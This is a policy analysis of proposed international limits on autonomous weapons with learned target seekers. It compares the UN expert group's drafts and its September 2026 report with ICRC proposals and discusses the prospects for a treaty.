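Weapons that search for radars or ships have no record of civilian injuries comparable to that of mines, and supporters of the newer weapons can cite this in reply. With learned seekers, however, such a record may remain absent only because mistakes go undiscovered. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies without a link behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it detected or attacked, even afterwards. If armies want to rely on the absence of known mistakes, they need to use the weapons in ways that would reveal mistakes.

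No test can settle whether a person should decide each killing. Stop Killer Robots fears that diplomats have concentrated so much on compliance with the law that they now play down the broader importance of human control over force. People who think a person should decide won't change their minds because a model's false-alarm rate has fallen to one in 10,000, while those who think the law of armed conflict is the only standard, as Russia's position implies, will see nothing left to object to. The two groups can agree on the tracker, because a person did decide, but they can't agree on weapons that search for people.

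### Limits that would carry the old conditions over

Several proposals would turn the conditions that made the older weapons tolerable into rules for the new ones. Most appeared in the UN expert group's December 2025 draft or in the ICRC's working paper. The last column shows what probably happened to each proposal in the report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026.

| Proposed limit | What it would preserve | September 2026 report |
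|---|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of attacks | A narrow class and a short, local search | Probably kept in some form |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | The advantage of hunting radars | Dropped by July and apparently not restored |
| No weapons that target people | The same, since older seekers looked for machines | Apparently not included |
| No significant change to the mission through learning in use | Behaviour that matches the tests | Probably kept in some form |
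| Legal review, repeated after significant changes | The link between review and weapon | Reviews kept, repeat reviews uncertain |
| Use only if people can anticipate and limit the effects | Predictability in the field | Probably kept |
| Adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functions | Predictability in testing | Removed |

The evidence for the "probably kept" entries is indirect. The ICRC praised the July draft for its detailed measures on human control and urged states not to lose them. The chair presented the report the week after the group adopted it by consensus, and told states that it still specifies how people exercise control. Some things did change late, and Austria complained in the same United Nations transcript that a few delegations had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

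The cuts are better documented. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists among them references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, and ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The text still requires human control and judgement for compliance with the law, and restricts systems that can't comply.

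Those cuts bear directly on learned seekers. Much of an older seeker's behavior depends on a signature list that the military can change the day before a mission. Training determines most of a learned seeker's behavior, so dropping design and development removes the stage where the most important choices are made. The chair did tell states that the report has measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and that people must be able to understand the weapon's anticipated effects. A government could read a testing requirement into that, but the cuts make it easier to avoid doing so.

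The limits on time, area and number of attacks are useful but contain no figures, so a state could meet the requirement with a limit of nine hours or 500 attacks. The limits would help most in the sea search, where planners can choose an area they know.

The December draft's rule on learning would stop a weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would prevent a searching weapon from adding a new kind of vehicle to its targets because the old ones had stopped appearing, but it would not obviously prevent a tracker from learning what a lorry looks like after an operator has marked it, since the mission stays the same. Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the corresponding paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised, including for self-protection. Self-protection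 could mean dodging an interceptor or attacking whoever fired it.

The same draft called for a review of any modification that has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Nobody knows how significant the impact of retraining a model is until they have tested the new version. The sensible reading is to repeat the full set of tests after every retraining and use the results to decide whether lawyers need to look again. On the day of adoption, Türkiye said that each state conducts legal reviews according to its own obligations, so states outside Additional Protocol I may do less.

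The draft also called for people to be able to deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" for the weapons to have a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves. Harpy would meet that requirement through self-destruction alone, so the wording does not ensure that anyone can call off an attack.

The ICRC's two additions would do the most to separate the three cases. The first asked states to ban weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 ban. The ICRC's reasons include the risk that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire such weapons. The second addition was a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The December draft had a looser version that referred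 only to "military objects", which might have allowed attacks on a civilian lorry while it carried shells.

Both additions are necessary because each covers cases the other misses. The ban on target profiles of people wouldn't stop a weapon that looks for pickups, even though it kills the people inside, so only the rule on military objectives by nature would stop it. Soldiers aren't objects, so that rule might not clearly protect them without the ban. Together they would rule out the land search for people and for ordinary vehicles. They would allow the sea search, an ordinary Harpy with a narrow signature list, and a land search for tanks. The tank search would still depend on the limits on time and area, and on a false-alarm rate that nobody has demonstrated.

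None of this binds anyone yet. In November 2026 the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Any limit written that way needs the agreement of the states that oppose limits. Stop Killer Robots has pointed out that other states could proceed without them, because Article 8 of the convention allows a majority of the parties, or at least 65, to call a negotiating conference. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations in September, though some of them may not want to go ahead without the main military powers. A treaty would also bind only the states that joined it.
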